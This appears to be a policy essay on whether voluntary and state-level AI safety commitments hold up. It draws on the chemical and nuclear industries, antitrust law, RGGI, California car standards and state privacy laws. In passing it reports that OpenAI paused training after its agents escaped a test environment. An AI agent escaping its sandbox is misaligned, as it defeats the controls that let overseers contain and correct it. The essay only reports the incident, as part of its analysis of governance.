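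A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic's staff had never described the old promise as conditional on what others did. If the company had meant that, it could have written it down. The objection seems right, because Anthropic could have made the same argument about rivals in 2023 but made the promise anyway. Much of the promise's value also came from having no such exception.

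Anthropic's reasoning still has some force, since a pause by one company does little if four others carry on. But conditional promises are also fragile. If five developers each hold back only as long as all the others do, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word in a given year, the chance that all five do so is 59 percent. After one defection, the other four are free to follow.

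Companies have also slowed down on their own since then. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment (Fortune, 2026). These pauses were responses to particular accidents, so they don't show that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals moved ahead, but they suggest that Kaplan's argument is too strong as a general rule.

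### What chemical makers and nuclear operators did

The chemical industry is the best-studied case of self-regulation without penalties. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code's subjects included pollution and accident prevention. For years no outsider checked compliance, and the association didn't expel members for falling short.

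*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic emissions data that federal law required factories to report, covering more than 3,600 factories, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members. The programme also attracted a disproportionate number of poor performers, presumably because heavy polluters gain more from a good label. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent.

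The same test would be hard to run on the Frontier Model Forum. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a law required members and non-members to report comparable figures. The closest equivalent for AI is the incident reports required by the state laws, which are confidential.

Nuclear power is the more hopeful case. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects every plant roughly every two years, using teams that include staff from other operators. It grades each plant and presents the grades at a meeting of the operators' chief executives. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account, takes its title from the operators' belief that one more accident could put them all out of business. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year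 in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s, though stricter federal rules in the same period account for some of the drop.

Peer pressure was not always enough. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism carried weight only after the shutdown. Its president then sent the owner a damning assessment meant for the company's board, and the two top executives soon left.

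Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and an accident at one would bring rules for all. More importantly, though, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in the 1980s sold power in their own territories and lost nothing by helping each other. The Forum also has no inspectors, while INPO has several hundred staff.

Washington may be starting to press developers to keep their commitments. The September accord committed its signatories to outside auditors, and the White House has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The piece also describes a new Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. If that's right, the accord has more force than its text suggests, but that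 force depends on one president's goodwill and could disappear as quickly as the 2023 executive order did.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to hold back together, which is the obvious solution if none will hold back alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits of most other agreements against the harm to competition. Joint work on how to test whether a model can help someone make nerve agents would very probably be legal, but an agreement to delay the next generation of models by six months looks a lot like a limit on output.

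Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced smog, and they settled the case.

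On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together and asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, although Altman thought the companies needn't wait for a waiver. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in a proposed class action, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less.

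*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", not to any company slowing down by itself. The suit may well fail, because supportive posts on social media are thin evidence of an agreement, but it could still make company lawyers more cautious. It also poses a problem for the new conditional frameworks, in which a company publicly promises to hold back if its rivals do. Such a promise is lawful as one company's policy, but a plaintiff could present several of them as an unwritten agreement.

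FTC chair Andrew Ferguson thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of the industry on the left are also suspicious, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the request as a ruse.

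Much safety work probably needs no antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. They may also lobby together for regulation. But companies face legal uncertainty. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they began asking the public about a replacement only in February 2026. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a plan, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months. A federal statute reduces the damages for registered joint research, but it doesn't help much because it is designed for formal contracts, which urgent safety work rarely has.

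In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing promises. The companies had wanted federal backing. A draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new oversight, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese report based on The Information.

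The planners' model is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, but its power comes from federal law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, a government agency approves its rules, and it can bar people from the business. The Standards Authority would have none of these legal supports. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside it at first. King and Lenox's work suggests that such a body needs penalties to change what its members do. But if three competitors punished a fourth for releasing a model too early, they would risk the lawsuit they fear.

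In theory, a state could solve this, because the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian scheme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market, even though Californians sold most of their raisins in other states. Later cases allow private companies to share this protection if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises them. California could therefore authorise developers to agree on release standards and have officials approve each one. No state has tried this with AI, and doing so would require far more expert staff than the frontier laws provide and provoke Congress more than a disclosure rule does.

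### Whether a legal duty leads companies to promise less

The state laws that require companies to follow their published frameworks could make voluntary promises enforceable, but they could also lead companies to promise as little as possible.

There is little evidence for the first effect. OpenAI's written promise on loss of control let outsiders accuse it of breaking the law rather than just its word, but California has not fined anyone for violating a framework.

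Competition is a better explanation than a wish to avoid fines for why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all loosened their commitments. Google and OpenAI added their conditions in early 2025, before California had a law like SB 53, and a $1 million fine is a small worry for Anthropic. Anthropic's timing does look suspicious, since it dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its stated reasons don't settle the matter, because a company would be unlikely to admit that it had cut a promise to avoid fines.

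Companies seem to have responded to SB 53 mainly by writing a compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the voluntary one, much as OpenAI later kept its Preparedness Framework. The legal duty applies most clearly to the compliance document, so a company can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and change them with less legal risk.

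The state laws' ban on misleading statements could still apply to a developer that kept advertising a voluntary safeguard after abandoning it. A legislature could also require the compliance document to include every promise about catastrophic risk that the company makes elsewhere. That would make the promises much easier to enforce and would be the first real test of whether developers then cut them.

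## What happened to state and city climate commitments

State and city climate rules have twice faced a hostile national government. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, and until 2021 his administration loosened federal limits on emissions from cars and power plants. President Biden reversed much of this, and since January 2025 Trump has been undoing Biden's work. Both times, governors, mayors and company executives promised to carry on without the federal government. Some of these promises were backed by laws that bound power plants or carmakers, while others were only announced targets, similar to the frameworks that AI developers have published and can rewrite.

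### A carbon market in the Northeast

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) started in 2009 with ten northeastern states and now has eleven members. They cap carbon dioxide emissions from their power plants and lower the cap over time. A plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits, and the states sell most of the allowances at auction. Each state runs the programme under its own law, so RGGI needs nothing from the federal government. The auctions had raised $8.6 billion by 2024, according to a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group (Courtin, 2026, *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*).

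Power plant emissions in the region have halved since 2005, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to RGGI, because fracking made natural gas cheap in the same years and gas replaced coal across the country. *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?* (Murray, Maniloff and Murray, 2014) tried to separate the causes, using data on 48 states from 1991 to 2011. It estimated how fuel prices, unemployment, weather, renewable energy mandates and RGGI affected how much each state used its coal, gas and oil plants. In its model, emissions in the region from 2009 to 2011 would have been 41 percent higher without RGGI. With RGGI in place but gas prices held at their 2008 level, they would have been 23.5 percent higher.

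Murray and Maniloff (2015) estimate that emissions would have been 24 percent higher without the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which means the programme cut them by about 19 percent. This accounts for about half of the region's fall in emissions. The cut is large for such a low carbon price. Plants emitted less than the early cap allowed, so the price stayed at the auction minimum of about $2 a ton, which adds about $2 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of coal power that might sell for $40. The working paper couldn't separate the effect of the price from that of the rest of the programme, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes in the Northeast after 2008. Maguire and Munasib compared the RGGI states with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match their earlier record, and found less coal power but no overall fall in carbon dioxide. The 24 percent estimate is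 probably somewhat high.

RGGI's weak early cap may matter more for AI than the estimate does. The cap at first required less than power companies were already doing, which is a common complaint about the frontier AI laws. But the states review the programme every few years, and in 2014 they cut the cap by almost half. Under the latest review, it will fall by about 8.5 million tons, roughly a tenth of the 2025 cap, each year from 2027 to 2033. New York was the first state to adopt the new limits, in August 2026, during the second federal retreat.

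### Power from across the border

Leakage is a serious problem for RGGI because electricity crosses state borders easily. PJM, the company that runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, generally calls on the cheapest plants first. When New Jersey makes its plants pay for carbon, their power costs more, and PJM takes more from states that don't charge for carbon.

Using detailed data on generation and transmission, Fell and Maniloff (2018) found in *Leakage in regional environmental policy* that coal power fell in the RGGI states while output from efficient gas plants rose in the regions around them. This leakage is fairly benign because, by Murray and colleagues' estimates, a unit of coal power emits about two and a half times as much as a unit of gas power. If gas power from Pennsylvania replaces the same amount of coal power from Maryland, emissions from that power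 still fall by about 60 percent.

RGGI's own monitoring is also mildly reassuring about leakage. RGGI reported that emissions from outside power serving nine member states were 4.6 percent lower in 2015 to 2017 than in 2006 to 2008. But plants everywhere were switching from coal to gas, so those emissions might have fallen further without leakage.

RGGI may since have begun to raise emissions. In *Summary Impact of RGGI on Electricity Prices and Generation Fleet Operation*, Rudkevich and Tabors (2025) simulated the PJM grid for 2025 with and without RGGI's charge, which they put at $20 a ton. By then New Jersey's plants were mostly efficient gas plants. The charge adds about $8 to each megawatt-hour they produce, enough for coal plants further west to undercut them. In the simulation, the charge cut emissions from gas plants in the three PJM states that belonged to RGGI by 3.5 million tons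 and raised emissions from other plants by 6.3 million tons, a net increase of 2.9 million tons a year. Nearly all of the increase comes from New Jersey's membership, since it is only 0.2 million tons when just Delaware and Maryland take part.

The simulation covers a single year and changes only the price of allowances. It leaves out what states did with the auction money, and it can't show whether a carbon price leads companies to close coal plants or build cleaner ones over a decade. But the mechanism is believable, and the problem gets worse as the price rises.

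States can reduce leakage by charging for imports. California's carbon market requires companies that import power from other states to hold allowances for it. *Integrating electricity markets* (2018) found that more trade with neighbouring states slightly lowered overall carbon emissions, which suggests little leakage, though it also cites less reassuring research. RGGI has no such charge. A proposal in Virginia would add costs to power from non-member states, but a state energy commission has delayed it (Paullin, 2026, *Change to regional greenhouse gas initiative intended to reduce carbon-emitting electricity imports*).

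### New Jersey, Virginia and Pennsylvania

Three states have left RGGI or repealed the rule that would have put them in it.

New Jersey was a founding member of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, announced in May 2011 that the state would leave, and it was out from January 2012. His Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, ordered a return in 2018, but writing the rules took nearly two years and the state rejoined on 1 January 2020, according to RGGI's *New Jersey Participation*. By one estimate, quoted in JD Supra's *Governor Murphy Signs Executive Order*, the state gave up $279 million in auction revenue while it was out.

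Virginia joined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) in 2021 under a state law. Its next governor, Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, objected to the cost, and in 2023 the state's air pollution board repealed the regulation. A judge ruled in November 2024 that the board had no power to do that. Only the legislature could repeal the regulation because a statute required it, according to Graham in *Judge rules Youngkin move to pull Virginia out of RGGI was ‘unlawful’*.

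After the ruling, Virginia stayed out while Youngkin's administration appealed. It returned on 1 July 2026 only because voters had elected Abigail Spanberger, who had promised to rejoin, and a new attorney general, who dropped the appeal. The statute went unenforced for two and a half years, even though a court had upheld it.

Virginia's emissions are an imperfect measure of what its RGGI membership achieved. They fell from 32.7 million tons in 2020 to 25.5 million in 2023, the last year of membership, then rose to 33.3 million by 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia’s Long-Awaited Return to RGGI Comes With New Challenges*. But data centres were driving up demand for power over the same period. Modelling by Dominion, the state's largest utility, also showed that paying for allowances led it to run its own plants less and buy more power from elsewhere, so part of the earlier fall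 was probably leakage, meaning that emissions moved elsewhere.

Pennsylvania is the most important case because its power plants emit more than those of all the other members combined, according to Mother Jones' *Pennsylvania Gov. Josh Shapiro Takes Flack for Ditching Regional Carbon Pact* (2025). Governor Tom Wolf ordered the state to join in 2019, and his officials finished the regulation in 2022, but the state never took part. A court suspended the regulation within days of its start and struck it down in 2023 as a tax that only the legislature could impose. Wolf's successor, Josh Shapiro, also a Democrat, appealed.

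Pennsylvania's highest court never ruled on the RGGI regulation. In November 2025 the state's budget was more than four months late, and schools and transit agencies were short of money. Senate Republicans wanted to leave RGGI, and Governor Shapiro and House Democrats agreed in order to get a budget. The bill passed by 156 votes to 47 in the House and 40 to 9 in the Senate, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania to Leave RGGI as Part of an Overdue Budget Deal*. NRDC's *Unprecedented* (2025), drawing on conversations with legislators, reports that many had concluded the court would strike the rule down anyway and that they should get something for it while they could. Shapiro became the first governor of either party to sign a law leaving RGGI.

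Studies disagree about how much climate benefit was lost by Pennsylvania not taking part in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). Penn State (2021) expected that if the state joined, a lot of its power generation and emissions would shift to other states, an effect known as leakage. Resources for the Future's *The Prospects for Pennsylvania as a RGGI Member* also modelled leakage, but found that joining would still have lowered national emissions. It projected that Pennsylvania's own emissions would be 84 percent below 2020 levels by 2030 if the state joined, compared with about 50 percent if it did not.

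### California's car standards

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative needs no federal permission, but California's car emissions standards need a Clean Air Act waiver, which the Environmental Protection Agency can refuse only on a few grounds. Other states can't write their own standards but can copy California's word for word. More than a dozen have copied at least some of them, and together with California they account for around 40 percent of the country's new car sales.

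In September 2019 the Trump administration withdrew the part of California's waiver that covered greenhouse gases and electric cars. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed with California that summer to follow a compromise standard nationwide, which looks like the California effect continuing without a legal requirement. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies and closed it some months later without charges. Other carmakers, including General Motors and Toyota, sided with the administration. EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, so the rule had lapsed for about two and a half years, the same as RGGI in Virginia.

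The second withdrawal will be much harder to reverse. In December 2024 EPA granted a waiver for California's plan to make all new cars zero-emission by 2035. In May 2025 Congress cancelled that waiver, and two others for trucks, under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn recent federal rules. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver isn't a rule under the Act. The Senate voted 51 to 44 to go ahead, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June. An agency can't reissue a rule "substantially the same" as one that Congress has cancelled, so a future president can't simply restore the waiver as Biden's EPA did.

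California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the Act. They have a good argument about what counts as a rule, but the Act bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it, and the states must first overcome that bar.

In the spring of 2025, before Congress voted, the governors of Maryland, a Democrat, and Vermont, a Republican, postponed enforcement of the electric car rule because they doubted that carmakers could meet it. The main truck makers had signed an agreement with California in 2023 to follow its truck rules whatever happened to the waivers, but in August 2025 four of them sued to get out of it, and the Justice Department joined them.

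### What the pledges added up to

On the day Trump announced the Paris withdrawal in 2017, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance. It now has about two dozen members with more than half of the country's population. By the Alliance's count, members' net emissions in 2023 were about a quarter below 2005 levels, while national emissions had fallen by less than a fifth. This comparison overstates the effect of the Alliance's pledge, because states already moving away from coal were more likely to join, and members' reductions also reflect cheap gas, federal subsidies and binding laws such as those implementing the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative.

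In *Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization* (2020), Nathan Hultman and colleagues added up the climate commitments of American states, cities and businesses, allowed for overlaps, and put the result into a model of the economy and energy system. They estimated that existing commitments would cut national emissions to 25 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. More ambitious action by the same bodies could bring the cut to 37 percent, and reaching 49 percent would also require a federal programme. If these estimates are right, states, cities and businesses could achieve roughly half to three-quarters of the 49 percent cut without Washington, provided they all met their commitments.

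Cities have mostly not kept their climate commitments. A 2020 Brookings Institution review by Samuel Markolf and colleagues found that only 45 of the 100 largest American cities had both a target for cutting emissions and an inventory to measure it against. About two-thirds of those 45 were behind schedule. A mayor controls the city's buildings and buses but has little say over the power stations and private cars that produce most of the emissions, so cities may miss their targets for lack of authority as much as lack of effort.

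European cities have done better. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020) looked at more than 1,000 cities that had joined the EU's Covenant of Mayors and found about 60 percent on track for their 2020 targets. That figure covers only cities that had reported their progress, and thousands of other signatories had not reported enough to judge. The cities were also working under binding national targets and a binding EU carbon market. Their results are therefore poor evidence of what cities can do when national governments retreat, but decent evidence that local pledges work better when national governments stay committed.

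### The net-zero alliances

In 2021, banks and insurers made climate commitments through two alliances convened by the United Nations, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance. Members promised to cut the emissions from their lending or underwriting to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets.

The insurers' alliance broke up first. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, suggesting that their joint targets might break antitrust law and demanding documents. Within weeks more than half of the roughly 30 members had left, including AXA, Allianz and Lloyd's. The alliance then dropped its requirement to set targets. It closed in 2024, and a discussion forum replaced it.

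The banks stayed in their climate alliance longer. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Trump's re-election, and the other five largest American banks followed within about five weeks. Canadian, Japanese and British banks left during 2025. The remaining members loosened their commitments that April, and the alliance shut down in October. Most banks said they would keep their own targets, but Wells Fargo abandoned its net-zero goals within about two months of leaving.

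No court had ruled against either alliance, but the cost of answering subpoenas and the risk of losing business in Republican states were enough. Advocates of public purchasing usually want it to support such commitments, but Texas used it against them in a 2021 law restricting state business with financial companies that it judged to be boycotting oil and gas. The pressure on the insurers came mostly from state officials, during the Biden presidency. Private bodies that try to stand in for a hostile federal government can therefore face hostile states as well, and the Standards Authority that three AI developers plan to launch could receive the same kind of letters.

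### What predicted survival

| Commitment | Legal basis | Needs federal permission | Money for the state | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGGI in New York and the other states that stayed | State law | No | Yes | In force since 2009; cap tightens from 2027 |
| RGGI in Virginia | Statute that required the rule | No | Nearly $830 million by 2023 | Out for two and a half years, then back |
| RGGI in New Jersey | Regulation | No | Yes, but little at early prices | Out for eight years, then back |
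| RGGI in Pennsylvania | Governor's order and a regulation | No | None, as it never started | Repealed |
| California's car standards | State regulation with a federal waiver | Yes | No | Lost in 2019, restored in 2022, lost again in 2025 |
| American city pledges | Announcement | No | No | Most of those with targets behind schedule |
| Net-zero alliances | Membership | No | No | Closed |

There are too few cases to separate the causes, but whether a policy needs federal permission seems to matter most. In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws, eight months before he gave a similar order about AI. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which doesn't need federal permission, continued its auctions. California's car standards were gone by June because Congress only had to revoke the federal waiver that allowed them.

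Virginia's statute did not keep the state in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, but it made the exit unlawful, which gave the next governor a quick way to rejoin. Pennsylvania's rule rested on a governor's order, so its opponents had a strong case in court and its defenders were discouraged by the time of the budget talks.

Whether revenue helps a climate program survive is harder to judge. Youngkin left RGGI although it had brought Virginia nearly $830 million, so revenue can't stop a determined governor. It may matter who has received the money. Of the $474.4 million meant for making Virginia homes more efficient, about $341.6 million was still unspent in 2026, according to Inside Climate News, and families still waiting for help have little political influence. Meanwhile everyone paid, and the monthly charge on a typical household bill, $2.39 in 2022, could now reach about $13. Virginia's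 new budget therefore returns 45 percent of the proceeds to households and small businesses. If that works, repealing RGGI will raise some people's bills, which is a much stronger deterrent than the loss of a flood protection grant.

By these measures the three frontier AI laws are in fairly good shape. Legislatures passed them, and they need nobody's permission, though they would under a federal floor with the Commerce Department as its judge. They raise no money beyond fees for their own administration, and hardly anyone would notice if they disappeared. But SB 53 doesn't appear on household electricity bills, whereas RGGI has had to survive despite what it costs voters. The frontier laws have few supporters and, so far, few opponents among the public. They would probably need more supporters if a state tried to tighten them as the RGGI states have tightened their cap.

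### Why the sums work differently for AI

Each ton of carbon that New York avoids emitting has the same climate benefit whatever Pennsylvania does, unless New York's cut causes emissions to rise elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2019) reported that the nine states then in RGGI produced about 7 percent of national emissions, and called their direct contribution to reducing global emissions "arguably negligible". But regulators could measure that contribution, and each additional state increased it.

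The danger from AI may be much less evenly spread. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that state rules halve the risk at four of them. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 4.9 percent to 3.0 percent. If instead the developer outside the rules has a 4 percent chance and the other four have 0.25 percent each, the total starts at 5.0 percent and the same rules reduce it only to 4.5 percent.

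| Illustrative case | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers at 1% each, four covered | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| One at 4% and not covered, four at 0.25% each and covered | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| One at 4% and covered, three of the other four covered | 5.0% | 2.6% |

The third row is the hopeful one. If the riskiest developer is also one of the biggest, it is probably OpenAI, Google or another company that the state laws clearly cover, and a rule that halves its risk would achieve most of the reduction in total risk. The second row fits better if the riskiest developer is a foreign company with no American assets, or a reckless start-up with too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer. A Pennsylvania power plant's emissions are public, but nobody knows which row describes the AI industry, so a state can't tell how much its law is achieving even if every covered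 company complies.

Leakage could make the second case worse. The state laws follow the user, so they resemble California's charge on imported power more than RGGI. But a customer who dislikes one developer's safeguards can switch to a company that ignores the rules, and that company might gain both revenue and staff if the rules are strict. If that raised the uncovered developer's risk from 4 percent to 4.5 percent, the total would return to 5.0 percent, erasing the gain. The present laws require too little to cause much leakage. A state that delayed releases or required costly safeguards would have to worry about it, as New Jersey should about the coal plants to its west.

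The number of states also matters less for AI than for climate. A twelfth state in RGGI would bring more power plants under the cap, but a fourth state that copied SB 53 would cover almost exactly the same developers as the first three. It would reduce the danger only if its law added a new requirement or covered a company the others had missed.

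## What happened to state privacy laws

On climate, states had to cope with a federal government that withdrew existing rules. On privacy, Congress has passed laws on particular subjects, such as medical records, credit reports and young children's data, but never a general one. States began to fill the gap more than twenty years ago. Their record is the best available evidence of what happens when Congress does not act for a long time. Inaction is also the most likely prospect for frontier AI in the next two years.

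### How breach notification reached every state

In 2002 hackers broke into a California payroll database that held details of about 265,000 state employees, and the state took weeks to tell the employees. That September the governor signed a law requiring companies and state agencies to tell Californians when somebody obtains their unencrypted personal data. The law took effect in July 2003, and no other state copied it until 2005.

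Other states followed California after ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, found that it had sold some to fraudsters. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. Attorneys general elsewhere demanded the same for their residents, and the company wrote to about 110,000 more people. More than twenty states passed notification laws within two years. Alabama became the last of the fifty in 2018, sixteen years after California passed its law, and Congress never had to act. ChoicePoint did not extend the rule to other states voluntarily, because it could easily send letters to Californians only.

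Breach notification laws had a small effect on identity theft. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft*, compared complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from states that had adopted a law with complaints from states that had not yet done so. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Since breaches caused at most 35 percent of the identity thefts with a known cause, that is about 2 percent of all identity theft. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reports that an early draft of the paper also found a 2 percent reduction. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because people who learn of a breach may be more likely to notice a theft and report it.

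*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) calls the question of whether breach notification laws work "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work*, argues that scholars have wrongly treated the laws as if they were all the same. Some make companies tell regulators as well as customers, some let victims sue, and they differ on how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anybody. On each point the frontier AI laws take the least public option, with confidential reports, no lawsuits by the public and, for most kinds of incident, no duty to report until harm has happened.

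### California's general law and the companies that applied it everywhere

California passed the first general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in June 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot and offered to withdraw it if legislators passed a bill instead. They passed one unanimously in about a week. The law lets Californians see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted, and tell the company not to sell it.

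Voters approved Mactaggart's second measure in November 2020. It created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), gave it at least $10 million a year, and allowed the legislature to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. Industry can therefore lobby for exceptions but can't easily persuade the legislature to gut the law. SB 53 has no such protection, so a simple majority could weaken it next year.

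Some companies extended the new rights beyond California. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would honour the CCPA's core rights throughout the United States, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, did the same for all its users. Others made changes only for Californians. In July 2020 Facebook introduced a "Limited Data Use" setting that advertisers could apply to people in California. Van Nortwick and Wilson crawled popular websites for *Setting the Bar Low* (2022) and found that some hid the legally required "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link from visitors outside the state.

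Cost probably explains the difference. A company that has built a form for deleting data spends little more by letting people in Ohio use it. But an advertising company loses money on each person who opts out of tracking, so it has a reason to offer that choice only where it must. By this logic, developers would apply measures that reduced their revenue per user, such as refusing to answer certain questions, only in the strict state if the law allowed it.

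### Virginia's version was easier to copy

By November 2026, 23 states had general privacy laws, according to CCIA (2026), a technology trade group. Byte Back (2026) counts 24. The difference is probably Florida, whose law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* lists four states that passed such laws in 2021 and 2022, after California, then eight in 2023 and seven in 2024. No state passed one in 2025. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026, and Republicans control three of those four states.

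Most of these states copied Virginia's law. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, Fitzgerald (2026) says the text began as a model that technology companies drafted. It first appeared in Washington State in 2019 and failed there. An industry lobbyist then encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce a similar bill, which became law in 2021. Fitzgerald is deputy director of EPIC, which graded the Virginia law F in a joint scorecard with the consumer group U.S. PIRG. In the 2024 edition, the two groups found that, of the 14 general privacy laws states had passed by then, all but California's followed this model.

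Under the Virginia model, a company can generally collect whatever data is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, so disclosing more purposes permits more collection. Connecticut's attorney general called his state's version an "exploitable standard". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and in Virginia a company that fixes a violation within 30 days of a warning pays no penalty. Supporters value the uniformity of these state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* calls the model a "bipartisan consensus approach" that more than 2,500 state legislators have backed.

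States have since strengthened the weaker model, however. Twelve now require companies to obey a browser setting that opts a person out of tracking on every site at once, and these laws protect about 80 million people, by Fitzgerald's count. Maryland limits companies to the data they need for the product a customer asked for, in language based on a federal bill that died in 2022. In September 2026 Delaware's governor signed restrictions on selling sensitive data that the advertising industry had opposed, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). Virginia itself has added rules, including a ban on selling some kinds of sensitive data.

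The weak version spread first, and several states then tightened it, usually within two to five years. That is better news for AI safety advocates than the copying alone, but the states that tightened had a law to amend and a regulator who could report its flaws. The copies are also becoming an argument for a federal ceiling, since the Chamber wants Congress to make the "consensus" version binding on California too.

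### How many companies comply, and what California fines them

In 2020, the year the CCPA took effect, Consumer Reports asked 543 Californians to tell 214 data brokers not to sell their data. For about 42 percent of the brokers, at least one of the three people assigned to each could not find the required link, and for about 13 percent none of the three could. Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers for *Mixed Signals* (2025). Its researchers switched on the browser signal, looked at products, and checked whether ads for those products followed them to other sites. Twelve of the 40 appeared to ignore the signal.

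Asking a company for one's own data works no better. For *Consumer Beware!* (2025), van Kempen and colleagues sent requests to more than 500 data brokers that had registered with the state, and over 40 percent never replied. Because these companies had registered as data brokers, they could hardly argue that the law didn't apply to them, as employers could under New York City's hiring-tool law.

Penalties under the CCPA came late. The attorney general could enforce the act from July 2020 but announced the first settlement, with the cosmetics chain Sephora, in August 2022. CalPrivacy issued its first fine under the act in March 2025, more than four years after voters created the agency. Penalties have become more frequent since then, and the table lists some of the main cases.

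| Company | Date | Penalty | Who acted | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Attorney general | Sold data without saying so and ignored opt-out signals |
| Honda | March 2025 | $632,500 | CalPrivacy | Asked for too much information before honouring an opt-out |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | CalPrivacy | No effective way to opt out |
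| General Motors | May 2026 | $12.75 million | Attorney general, district attorneys and CalPrivacy | Shared data from connected cars |
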